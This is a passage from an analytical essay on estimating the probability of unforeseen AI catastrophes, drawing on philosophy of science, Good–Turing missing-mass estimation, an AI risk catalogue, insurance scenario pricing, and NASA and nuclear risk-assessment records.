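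- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, both with positive credence, the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

Given these assumptions, a failed search for alternatives raises the probability that the theory is adequate. This holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain that there are.

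The proof doesn't establish how large the increase is, and a search can also fail because the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Suppose there are equally likely to be no alternatives or many, and the problem is, independently, equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are many alternatives, a search fails 10 percent of the time on an easy problem and 90 percent of the time on a hard one. After a failed search, the probability that there are no alternatives rises from 50 to 67 percent, but the probability that the problem is hard also rises, from 50 to 63 percent. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases a failed search will be stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that there are no alternatives.

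Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, gives a formula for the size of the effect. If a is the prior probability that no rivals exist, and s is the probability that the search would have found one if any did, then

P(no rivals given none found) = 1 / (1 + (1 − s)(1/a − 1))

If the prior probability that a theory has no unconceived alternatives is 20 percent, a failed search that had a 50 percent chance of finding any that existed raises it to 33 percent. A failed search with a 90 percent chance raises it to 71 percent, and one with a 99 percent chance raises it to 96 percent. According to Dellsén, the strength of a search depends on factors such as how long scientists have accepted the theory and how their community works.

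An analyst can't yet use this argument to reduce R, because writers are still adding AI scenarios to the list. Judging whether they are slowing down requires the statistics of unseen kinds. If the additions did stop, she would still have to ask whether s was high. For example, a search in 1930 for the dangers of computers would have found very little, because there were no computers to study.

She would learn more from a failed search for disasters than from a failed search for futures in general. Most people who write AI scenarios for safety research are looking for catastrophes. If they searched long and competently and found no new ones, that would be evidence against the catastrophic part of R, and so would directly affect the residual credence, whatever happened to P(R).

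### What the experts of 1930 would have missed

In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies something like Stanford's argument to hazards. He imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, meaning threats of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The list would have omitted nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938, and engineered pandemics, because nobody could yet engineer genes. Scientists began to discuss the dangers of AI seriously only in the 1950s. Nobody described nuclear winter, the mechanism by which a nuclear war might threaten the species, until nearly forty years after the first atomic bombs in 1945.

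To recognize hazards, people also needed a concept to group them under. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* describes how the idea of human extinction took its present form only after a long series of distinctions and discoveries.

The 1930 case is a little weaker than it looks, because some of the omitted risks had already been conceived. The hypothesis that people could warm the planet dates from 1896, though it gained little support until the 1960s. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers rise up and exterminate humanity. A committee that read widely enough could have listed all three risks. But it would have lacked a reason to take them seriously, and Magnus's example of relativity suggests that omitting them need not have been a mistake at the time.

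Very few people have tried to estimate the probability of risks that today's lists omit. Ord has, and so have Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), whose *12 Risks with infinite impact* includes "unknown consequences" as a separate risk. Both sets of estimates cover a hundred years, though their categories don't match exactly.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
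| AI | 10% | 0–10% |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Unforeseen risks | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Supervolcano | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| Asteroid | 0.0001% | 0.00013% |

In both estimates, unforeseen risks matter more than most of the named risks, but the figures differ by a factor of more than thirty, which is more than an order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are not completely objective and are meant only to be of the right order of magnitude.

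Pamlin and Armstrong's category covers possibilities that individually seem absurd. Vice mentions a video game so addictive that people die rather than pause it, and animals that experimenters make more intelligent than humans. Pamlin and Armstrong defend the category by saying that "many of today's risks would have sounded ridiculous to people from the past". That is true, but many things that never became risks would also have sounded ridiculous.

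An analyst can't use either figure as her credence in unspecified AI catastrophes, because both cover unforeseen hazards in general. An AI catastrophe by a route nobody has described would belong in the row for AI.

### From missed theories to missed catastrophes

Stanford's cases and the 1930 case both support a high P(R). The century after 1930 contained nuclear weapons, computers and genetic engineering, so a list of detailed futures written that year would almost certainly have left out the real one. But the inference from "we will miss important developments" to "we will miss catastrophes" needs further support. Darwin missed the common cause of inherited features, which biologists came to regard as the truth, whereas the experts of 1930 missed nuclear weapons, which later experts consider dangerous but which haven't caused human extinction.

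This is not strong evidence that unlisted futures are safe, because it is a single case and nobody would be here to report one that ended in extinction. *Extinction of the human species* notes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or are entirely unprecedented. The historical rarity of the first kind suggests a low P(C given R). The record provides little evidence about how often the second kind occurs, and unconceived consequences of a new technology are likely to be unprecedented.

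Without a separate argument about P(C given R), accounting for the historical record can even lower an estimate of total risk. In the analyst's original table, R had a credence of 30 percent and her most probable scenario, in which people keep control, had 52 percent. Suppose Stanford persuades her that R should be at least as probable as that scenario, and she scales down all the listed scenarios proportionally until the two are equal. R rises to 43 percent. If she still thinks 5 percent of unlisted futures are catastrophic, the residual credence rises from 1.5 to 2.1 percent, but the listed risk falls from 6 to 4.9 percent, and her total drops from 7.5 to 7.0 percent. Her total falls because she thinks listed futures are more likely to be catastrophic on average, at 8.6 percent, than unlisted ones. If she had put P(C given R) at 20 percent, the same change would have raised her total from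 12 to 13.4 percent.

The order in which people recognized hazards bears on P(C given R) and is one possible source of the missing argument. In Ord's table, asteroids and volcanoes, which have always been there, have the lowest risk estimates. Nuclear war and climate change, products of industrial technology, have higher ones, and technologies still in development have the highest. If the trend continues, the risks nobody has discovered yet will be worse still. However, the trend is in people's estimates, and the newest risks are also the ones people understand least.

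### Whether obscure risks are overrated

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that new risks could worry us more than old ones even if they were no more dangerous. A thoughtful person who first hears of a hazard that many experts take seriously may reasonably give a credence of about 10 percent that it is a major threat to human survival. Research will probably reduce that worry, as it did for overpopulation, which alarmed serious people in the 1960s and 1970s. Where research is difficult, the credence stays at 10 percent. The author thinks this may explain much of the concern about AI, because people studying climate change have validated models and precise concepts, while people studying AI rely on rough analogies and words like "intelligence".

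In the comments, the author describes two slot machines, each of which either always pays or never does. You can't see the payouts, and you give each machine a 10 percent chance of being the kind that pays. The first has a model number, so you can call the manufacturer. The second has no markings. You will probably soon learn that the first never pays. The second will then look better, but only because you couldn't investigate it.

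A probable future fall in our estimates of speculative risks is no reason to lower them now, because it is offset by a small chance of a large rise. Research on the unmarked machine would have a 90 percent chance of taking your credence to zero and a 10 percent chance of taking it to one, so your expected credence afterward is still 10 percent. The title suggests that we should lower our estimates now, but the author doesn't draw that conclusion.

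A commenter argues that an initial credence of 10 percent is too high. If 99 out of 100 alarming ideas eventually settle at 1 percent and one turns out to be certain doom, the initial credence should be about 2 percent. The author replies that 10 percent is meant only for the few most plausible candidates, perhaps nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation, and that most ideas, such as extinction through the collapse of honeybees, should start below 1 percent.

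Closer study has raised estimates of some risks and lowered estimates of others. For decades people feared that nuclear war would end humanity, but they didn't know quite how until scientists found a possible mechanism in nuclear winter. Global warming went from a neglected hypothesis to a recognized danger. These cases don't show that the increases offset the decreases, and Ord still puts the existential risk from nuclear war and climate change at only 0.1 percent each.

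Suppose research has now shown that three of the six candidates (overpopulation, climate change and nuclear war) are not major threats to survival. This is weak evidence against a 10 percent starting point. If each independently began with a 10 percent chance of being a major threat, the chance that none of the three would be was 0.9³, or 73 percent. The result was therefore likely whether the original worry was reasonable or inflated.

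No one can study unconceived scenarios one by one, so research can't reduce the analyst's credence in them as it reduced the credence in overpopulation. Discounting her 5 percent for P(C given R) in advance to make up for this would require evidence that people's initial credences are too high, and the history of known hazards is too short to provide it.

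## Estimating unseen kinds from the rate of discovery

Magnus doubted that case studies from the history of science would ever yield a rate at which lists are incomplete. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey an unfamiliar forest, and they do estimate a rate. The more often the animals they record belong to new species, the more they have probably missed. Statisticians call this the species sampling problem. They estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all kinds that have not yet appeared in the sample. An analyst who could sample AI futures in the same way would have a well-founded value for P(R).

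Suppose a naturalist records 60 animals of 20 species, and six of those species appear only once. She wants to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a species she hasn't recorded. A rule from 1838 gives 1.2 percent, while a formula that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing gives 10 percent.

### De Morgan's rule

The older rule extends one by Pierre-Simon Laplace. If there are t possible kinds, and kind j has turned up nⱼ times in N draws, Laplace puts the chance that the next draw is of kind j at (nⱼ + 1) / (N + t). In effect, he credits every kind with one imaginary sighting before the sampling starts. His rule needs a complete list of kinds. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan wanted to allow for "sorts not yet come out", so he added one more category for anything new and gave it an imaginary sighting too:

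P(kind j next) = (nⱼ + 1) / (N + t + 1)

P(new kind next) = 1 / (N + t + 1)

With 60 draws and 20 kinds, the chance of a new kind is 1/81, or about 1.2 percent.

De Morgan's justification was unclear, and Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* gives a better one. An urn starts with one black ball and t balls of different colours, one for each known species. After drawing a coloured ball, we return it with another of the same colour. After drawing the black ball, we return it with a ball of a new colour. After N draws the urn holds N + t + 1 balls, only one of them black.

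The figure of 1/81 depends on what t means. De Morgan took it to be the number of species in the sample so far. Zabell prefers to fix it at the number of species known before the sampling began. If the naturalist knew of none beforehand, her chance of finding a new species next is 1/61, or 1.6 percent. If she already knew all 20, it is still 1/81, but then none of her 60 animals belonged to a new species, so one would expect a low chance that the next will.

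The choice matters because of an assumption called exchangeability. A series of draws is exchangeable for someone if the probability she gives it depends only on how often each kind turns up, not on the order. The naturalist can't apply this directly to species she has never heard of, because before she sees a giant panda she can't give a probability that the third animal will be one. Zabell, drawing on work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, applies the assumption to the pattern of repeats. The naturalist can say in advance how likely the third animal is to belong to the same species as the first, whichever species that turns out to be.

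De Morgan's own reading of t violates this assumption. Suppose three draws yield two animals of one species and one of another. If the odd one comes last, his rule gives that order a probability of 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/6. If it comes second, the probability is 1/3 × 2/5, or 2/15. With t fixed at zero, both orders have a probability of 1/6.

Fixing t removes that inconsistency, but the chance of a new species then doesn't depend on how many species have already been found. The naturalist who arrived knowing nothing gets 1.6 percent whether her 60 animals belonged to one species or to 60. Zabell allows the black ball to have a weight θ other than 1, which makes the chance of a new species θ / (N + θ). He also derives the rule from a natural way of representing ignorance about unknown kinds, but that derivation works for any positive θ, and only θ = 1 gives De Morgan's figure.

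The naturalist's data count heavily against θ = 1. With that weight, 60 draws should yield an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/60 = 4.7 species, but she found 20. A weight of about 10 would make 20 the expected number and give her a 10/70, or 14 percent, chance of a new species on the next draw. So most of the gap between 1.2 and 10 percent comes from a weight that De Morgan fixed before seeing any data. Someone who didn't want to choose one weight could report the range of answers from several, as imprecise probability allows.

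### The Good–Turing estimate

Turing noticed, during his codebreaking work in the Second World War, that the number of kinds seen exactly once is informative about the kinds not seen at all. His assistant, the statistician I. J. Good, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, credits him with the central formula and derives it. If n₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in N draws, then

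missing mass ≈ n₁ / N

For the naturalist, this is 6/60, or 10 percent.

She could remove each animal from her records in turn and check whether its species still appears among the other 59. It would for 54 of the animals, but not for the six whose species she saw only once. If the order of the draws carries no information, any of the 60 animals was equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the last animal was a new species is six in 60. Strictly, this estimates the chance of a new species on the 60th draw, but the chance on the 61st will hardly differ.

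Suppose a species makes up a share p of the population. The chance that it appears exactly once in N draws is N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The chance that it is absent from the first N − 1 draws and appears on the next is p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The first expression is N times the second for every species, so the same ratio holds when each is summed over all species, seen and unseen. The expected number of species seen exactly once is therefore N times the expected missing mass after N − 1 draws, regardless of how many species there are or how common each one is.

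The two methods differ most when the sample is extreme.

| Sample of 60 draws | De Morgan, t counted from the sample | De Morgan, no kinds known in advance | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind, seen 60 times | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 20 kinds, six of them seen once | 1.2% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 60 kinds, each seen once | 0.8% | 1.6% | 100% |

On De Morgan's own reading, the chance of another surprise falls as surprises accumulate, when it should rise. The Good–Turing column moves in the right direction, though neither 0 nor 100 percent is believable from 60 draws. Good warns that the method works better when n₁ is larger, and here it is only six. He treats the variance of such a count as roughly equal to the count itself, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4. One standard deviation either side of the estimate is roughly 6 to 14 percent, still well above 1.2 percent.

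Even if the naturalist knows that the missing mass is 10 percent, she can't tell how many species she has missed. She could have missed ten that each make up 1 percent of the population, or a thousand that each make up 0.01 percent.

### Discovery rates in a catalogue of AI risks

An analyst can sample the large literature on what might happen, since there is only one future and so no sample of futures in which to count kinds of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects published lists of AI risks and sorts their contents into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm, and AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. The March 2026 version covers 74 documents and 1,725 entries, where an entry is any category or subcategory of risk that a document presents.

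The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the number of documents and the approximate number of entries that each version added. The business school MIT Sloan described the first version as having 23 subdomains. For the last column of the table, one can use Slattery and colleagues' published coding of the subdomains each document covers.

| Version | Documents added | Entries added | Entries per new document | Subdomains covered for the first time |
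|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 | 0 |
| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 | 0 |

(The rounded additions come to rather more than 1,725.)

The discovery of new entries shows no sign of slowing, but nearly all the subdomains appeared early. In the catalogue's numbering, the first 11 documents cover 23 of the 24 subdomains, and the next 49 add none. The 61st adds the last, multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or by setting off a chain of failures.

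The Good–Turing argument carries over to documents with a small change. Since one document can cover many subdomains, the formula gives the expected number of new subdomains in the next document, which is the number of subdomains that exactly one document covers, divided by the number of documents. After the second version, 54 documents had entries that fitted the scheme, and only one subdomain, the welfare and rights of AI systems, appeared in a single document. The estimate was therefore 1/54 of a new subdomain per document, or 0.17 for the nine documents of the third version. Those nine documents added one new subdomain, which is not strong evidence against the method but doesn't support it either.

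A second document now covers AI welfare and five now cover multi-agent risks, so no subdomain appears in only one document and the estimate is zero. An analyst who accepted this estimate without question would conclude that people have thought of every kind of AI risk.

Part of the zero comes from how Slattery and colleagues made the categories. They revised an existing scheme until it could accommodate all the relevant risks they had collected, adding a category only if they judged it necessary. A risk that resembles nothing else may therefore end up in the nearest existing subdomain. They also left 219 of the 1,725 entries out of the subdomain scheme because they lacked detail or didn't fit the definition of a risk. Those entries could easily include an unfamiliar idea that was badly described.

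### Where the inference breaks

Good's formula requires a random sample, and the catalogue is far from random. Slattery and colleagues found 21 of their 74 documents by searching databases and the other 53 by following citations or taking recommendations. Weidinger is the first author of three of the documents. The 2021 and 2022 ones each cover 13 subdomains and have at least 12 in common, and the 2022 list was also the starting point for the subdomain scheme. One team's view of the field is therefore in the sample three times and also shaped the categories.

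Copying makes the estimate too low. Suppose the naturalist adds six draws to the sample of 60, each repeating a different one of the six kinds seen once. No kind has now been seen exactly once, so the estimated missing mass falls from 10 percent to zero. In a forest, that would be good evidence that few species remain unseen. It isn't good evidence if the draws are documents with items copied from earlier lists, because copying involves no new search.

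The search rules have a similar effect. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded papers about a single category of risk. That is sensible for their purpose, but a new kind of risk probably first appears in that sort of paper.

How broadly we define a kind matters even more. If each subdomain is a kind, the catalogue's estimated missing mass is zero. If each entry is a separate kind, every kind has appeared once and the estimate is 100 percent. Equal weighting also depended on the choice of partition, and here too we can't tell from the sample which division is right. Biologists have reasonably good grounds for separating one species from another, but kinds of AI risk are harder to separate. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to government surveillance, and an analyst could defend treating these as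 one kind or as two.

Kingman's theory bears on this choice because it implies that, in an endless exchangeable series, a kind that has appeared once will either never appear again or appear infinitely many times. A scenario detailed enough to name the companies and the year never recurs, so a sample of such scenarios would consist entirely of kinds seen once. Broad categories do recur, but they are too broad to capture what the analyst is worried about. Gradual disempowerment, for example, would have belonged to the subdomain "loss of human agency and autonomy" before anyone had described it. A list of subdomains can therefore be complete while any number of scenarios remain unconceived.

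Exchangeability also fails because the subject is changing. All five documents that cover multi-agent risks date from 2024 or 2025, when AI systems that act on their own were becoming common. Earlier writers had less reason to think about what happens when many such systems interact. Future systems will presumably lead writers to identify further risks that today's documents don't mention, and an estimate that treats documents from 2016 and 2036 as interchangeable can't allow for that.

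Even a perfect sample of documents would only show which risks people write about. The catalogue doesn't record how likely or how severe the risks are, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. AI welfare appears in 3 percent of the documents and AI with conflicting goals in 49 percent, but neither figure is the probability of an event. A missing mass of 10 percent would mean that about a tenth of the risks people mention next will be new to the list. P(R) is about what will actually happen, and it could be much higher or lower than the missing mass, since writers may dwell on dramatic possibilities that never happen and overlook dull ones that do.

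Some compilers do start from events. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, one document in its December 2025 version classifies 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and another draws on 135 incidents involving chatbots. A Good–Turing estimate from such records would give the chance that the next reported incident is of a new kind, which is the right sort of quantity. But none of these incidents is an AI catastrophe, and a formula based on repeat sightings can't support an inference from a chatbot's bad advice to human extinction. The history of recognized extinction risks covers outcomes of the right scale but contains far too few cases for such an estimate.

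With a suitable sample, the method could in principle estimate both factors of the residual credence. Suppose the 60 draws were futures of comparable worlds, and two of the six kinds seen once were catastrophic. Removing one draw at a time, as before, gives a chance of 2/60, or 3.3 percent, that the next future would be both of a new kind and catastrophic. This is the residual credence, the product of a P(R) of 10 percent and a P(C given R) of one third. None of the methods covered so far comes this close to estimating both factors from data.

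This method can't work for AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe that ends the record never appears in the sample. Suppose that each draw has a 2 percent chance of being an event that leaves nobody to continue the list. About 30 percent of the time, sixty draws will pass without one, and the survivors will have none on their list. The number of kinds they have seen once, n₁, will be the same on average as if the chance of a fatal event were 0.1 percent, so n₁ can't be used to estimate that chance. Exchangeability also fails, since a fatal event can only be the last draw in a series. A permanent loss of control might leave people alive to write about it, but it can't be in any sample that people compile while they still have control.

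### Pricing scenarios one at a time

Carpenter and colleagues want teams to look for unseen kinds of catastrophe by continually inventing scenarios for underwriters to price. They base this on an exercise from American terrorism insurance, in which the government asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the scenario specifies the street corner, the quantity of explosive and the wind direction so that underwriters have something definite to price.

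In each round of the AI version, an agency writes one detailed catastrophe scenario. Underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost, and update their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines the results, publishes them and writes another scenario. Under the proposal, the writers and underwriters work independently. The exercise is expected to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency, because a vague worry has to become a definite story before anyone prices it.

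The mathematics adds up the paper's three groups of events:

total risk = observed + imagined + unimagined

The agency publishes what Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate. This is the sum of the expected losses from observed and imagined events, where each event's expected loss is its estimated frequency times its estimated cost. The estimate excludes the unimagined part of the total by definition, and Carpenter and colleagues say the procedure doesn't change what anyone knows about unimagined scenarios.

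Suppose the observed events carry an expected loss of $1 billion a year and the scenarios written so far another $3 billion, so the published estimate is $4 billion. The agency writes a new scenario, and underwriters give it a yearly chance of one in a thousand and a cost of $500 billion. That raises the estimate by $0.5 billion, to $4.5 billion. The total risk hasn't changed, because the $0.5 billion has moved from the unimagined part to the imagined part. The agency publishes the same $4.5 billion whether the unimagined part has fallen from $0.5 billion to zero or from $50 billion to $49.5 billion.

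Carpenter and colleagues' proof that speculation improves on looking only at history leaves out the unimagined risk, because neither of the analysts they compare can detect it. One analyst writes scenarios, and the other writes none but still picks up some fraction of the imagined risk. In the example before the new scenario is added, an analyst who picked up half of the imagined risk would arrive at $2.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion below the $4 billion estimate. Nobody knows how far $4 billion falls short of the total. In a footnote, they add that speculating could make matters worse in one respect, since an analyst who knows she has speculated diligently may underestimate what is left, whereas one who hasn't might assume that it is very large.

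The amount each round adds is an unreliable guide to how much is left. An analyst who saw successive scenarios worth $2 billion, $1 billion and $0.5 billion could extend the series and conclude that only another $0.5 billion remained. But writers will tend to start with the scenarios that seem most important to them, so the order of the rounds is informative and exchangeability fails. The additions would also shrink if the writers were running out of ideas.

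Separate teams would produce a better sample. Suppose ten teams each wrote six scenarios without reading one another's work, and the 60 scenarios fell into 20 kinds, six of which only one team had thought of. About a tenth of an eleventh team's scenarios would then be of new kinds. If the six scenarios that only one team had thought of carried a combined expected loss of $3 billion, then by the same reasoning the next scenario would add an expected $3 billion divided by 60, or $50 million. The agency could use that figure to decide whether another round was worth paying for. To estimate the total expected loss from unimagined scenarios, it would also need to know how quickly the additions would shrink over all later rounds, and whether there are catastrophes that no such team would ever think of.

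## How much risk engineers and forecasters have left off their lists

In probabilistic risk assessment, safety engineers also list the ways something can go wrong, estimate a probability for each and add them up. Unlike analysts of AI catastrophe, they can sometimes compare their total with how often the machine actually failed. This comparison can give a usable figure for the risk missing from a list, which Stanford's historical cases and a Good–Turing estimate from documents did not.

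*Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) uses road deaths to explain why such totals tend to be too low. People estimate road deaths from existing statistics. Someone who instead tried to imagine every way one driver might hit another, with little experience of bad weather or drunk drivers, would leave out quite a lot. The builders of a new rocket are in much the same position. They also usually want to show that the rocket meets a risk target, so they tend to stop adding detail once the estimated risk looks low enough.

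### Early rocket failures

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares calculated and actual risk across several industries. It groups together unknown risks, which nobody identified, and underappreciated risks, which somebody identified but rated too low. For the AI analyst, an unknown risk belongs in R, while an underappreciated risk is a row in her table with too small a number.

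Their largest dataset covers 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. Fifteen of these flew at least five times, and 21 of the 75 launches that make up their first five flights failed, or 28 percent. The failure rate over all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems was about 7 percent.

The early excess varied widely. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, Benjamin and colleagues put the initial risk at about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. Delta had almost no excess because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Most of these programs never had a full risk assessment, so the risk from known causes is an inference from the pattern of failures.

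Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, use a more favorable sample. They count only developers with at least five successful launches behind them, and only the first two flights of each new or substantially modified vehicle since 1980. Still, 15 of the 151 flights failed, about one in ten. They say an average vehicle's first flight can be ten times as risky as a flight once it is mature. Risk assessments typically describe the mature vehicle, after testing and flying have exposed the early faults.

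The risk falls as a program makes more flights. In the four programs that Benjamin and colleagues charted, the probability of loss halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each fault after it appeared.

### The Space Shuttle

In 1982 one consultancy put the risk of losing a Shuttle's crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. The next year another firm put it at about 1 in 35. In 2011 analysts used a model that included everything the program had learned and estimated that the risk on the first flight had been 1 in 12.

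With the 1982 figure as the baseline, the true risk would be more than 80 times the calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues use a much better baseline: the risk a detailed assessment would have found if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had not happened. To estimate this, one of them took the 2011 model and lowered its probabilities for the two kinds of failure that those accidents revealed. By this standard, the true risk was about five times the calculated risk just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, and about three times before the 87th.

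The factor of five therefore measures what a very good list would have missed, and a hasty list could miss far more. It also counts only the omissions that later came to light, so a fault that never destroyed a Shuttle and that nobody noticed is in neither number.

Engineers had underestimated the risks that caused both accidents. Before Challenger, they knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and before Columbia they knew that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter, but many successful flights had made them too confident. The Shuttle is therefore good evidence that analysts can rate listed scenarios several times too low, but weak evidence about R. An AI analyst who gives 3 percent to "AI systems seize control" could be wrong by a factor of five even if her list were complete.

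### The recommended margins

NASA sets a threshold for the probability of loss it will tolerate on each kind of crewed mission. Project managers routinely hold reserves of money, time and mass, but Benjamin and colleagues found that safety policy did not require an equivalent reserve for risks left out of the calculated probability. They propose one, expressed as the ratio of omitted risk to calculated risk.

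| Omitted risk ÷ calculated risk | Kind of system | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent, with risk no longer falling | Mature rockets |
| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | Delta |
| About 2 | New, with moderate time pressure and cost ranking at least equal with safety | Atlas |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule ranking at least equal with safety | Shuttle |
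| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, and technology well beyond what the designers know | Molniya and Soyuz |

With a ratio of 4, the total risk is five times the calculated risk. To keep the total below a threshold of 1 in 100, engineers would have to get the calculated risk below 1 in 500.

Benjamin and colleagues call a ratio of 4 typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience. "Typical" may be too strong, because they looked at programs with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses, as they explain in a shorter version of the study (Benjamin et al., 2014). A program with a complete list of risks and no accidents would not have been an obvious candidate for inclusion.

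Youngblood and Dezfuli also rely on the launch record, but they are cautious about using it to predict how a first flight will go. They think it supports little more than expecting "a very real chance" of failure somewhere in the first several flights. They also reject the idea that a new system will eventually settle at its calculated risk. That figure is a best case, which engineers reach only if they remove every fault the calculation left out without creating another. For example, after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's tank, more debris began to hit the orbiter. In the hindsight model, the change raised the risk by about 80 percent.

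### Nuclear reactors

The first full risk assessment of nuclear power, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, predicted one core melt for every 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 years and had three accidents with core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 years of operation, so the rate at that point was ten times the prediction.

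Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the 1975 study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions of a kind that no risk assessment covered at the time. So the unknown part of the risk looks larger for nuclear reactors than for the Shuttle.

But three accidents are a small sample. The predicted rate implies 0.75 accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more at that rate is about 4 percent. The usual 95 percent interval for the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted rate runs from about 0.8 to 12. The 1975 study was also about American reactors, and two of the accidents happened elsewhere.

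Other experts had doubted the study long before there was a record to compare it with. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes a 1978 official review whose members were "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much. American regulators deal with part of this uncertainty by requiring safety systems that still work when a component fails. A backup can help against failures that nobody listed, unless the same event disables both the backup and the main system. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

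### "All other problems"

Omissions would matter less if people allowed enough for them unprompted. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people do, using a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the causes of a failure into branches. The full version of their tree, which covered reasons a car might not start, had six main branches, for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

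Some participants received a tree with three of the six branches missing and a warning in the instructions that the remaining categories probably didn't cover everything. Anyone who properly accounted for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems".

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "all other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
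| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Professional mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

With the full tree, students had given "all other" 7.8 percent and mechanics 6.0 percent. People raised that share when branches disappeared, but by much too little. The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, did only somewhat better than the students. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

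Nobody counted real breakdowns, so the last column comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, and either group could have been wrong about how cars actually break down.

The share given to "all other" corresponds to the share of AI catastrophes from unlisted scenarios. In the analyst's original table, this is 1.5 out of 7.5 points, or 20 percent. If she underrates it by the same factor as the mechanics, it should be 41 percent. Keeping her listed risk at 6 percent would then raise her residual credence to 4.2 percent and her total to 10.2 percent. But the mechanics neglected causes they would have recognized at once, so the experiment bears most directly on scenarios that are missing from one analyst's list but present on someone else's. Nobody has a full tree that includes unconceived scenarios, so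 nobody can calculate what their share should have been.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), file them under a vaguely labelled branch that is still there (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and had people generate causes as a separate task. How to correct an estimate depends on which explanation applies. If an analyst has filed unlisted catastrophes under a listed heading, her residual credence is too small, but her total may be about right. If she never thought of them, both are too low.

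*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports experiments in which people who knew more about the subject showed less bias, though they too failed to allow fully for the missing branches.

### Naming scenarios raises the total

Trying to fix this by naming as many scenarios as possible creates a bias of its own. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) reports that people considered a branch more important when it was split in two. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) gives a general account of such effects, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and so may give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently.

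Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. As Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the theory, the judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A₁ and A₂ are two separate ways for A to happen, and together cover it, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

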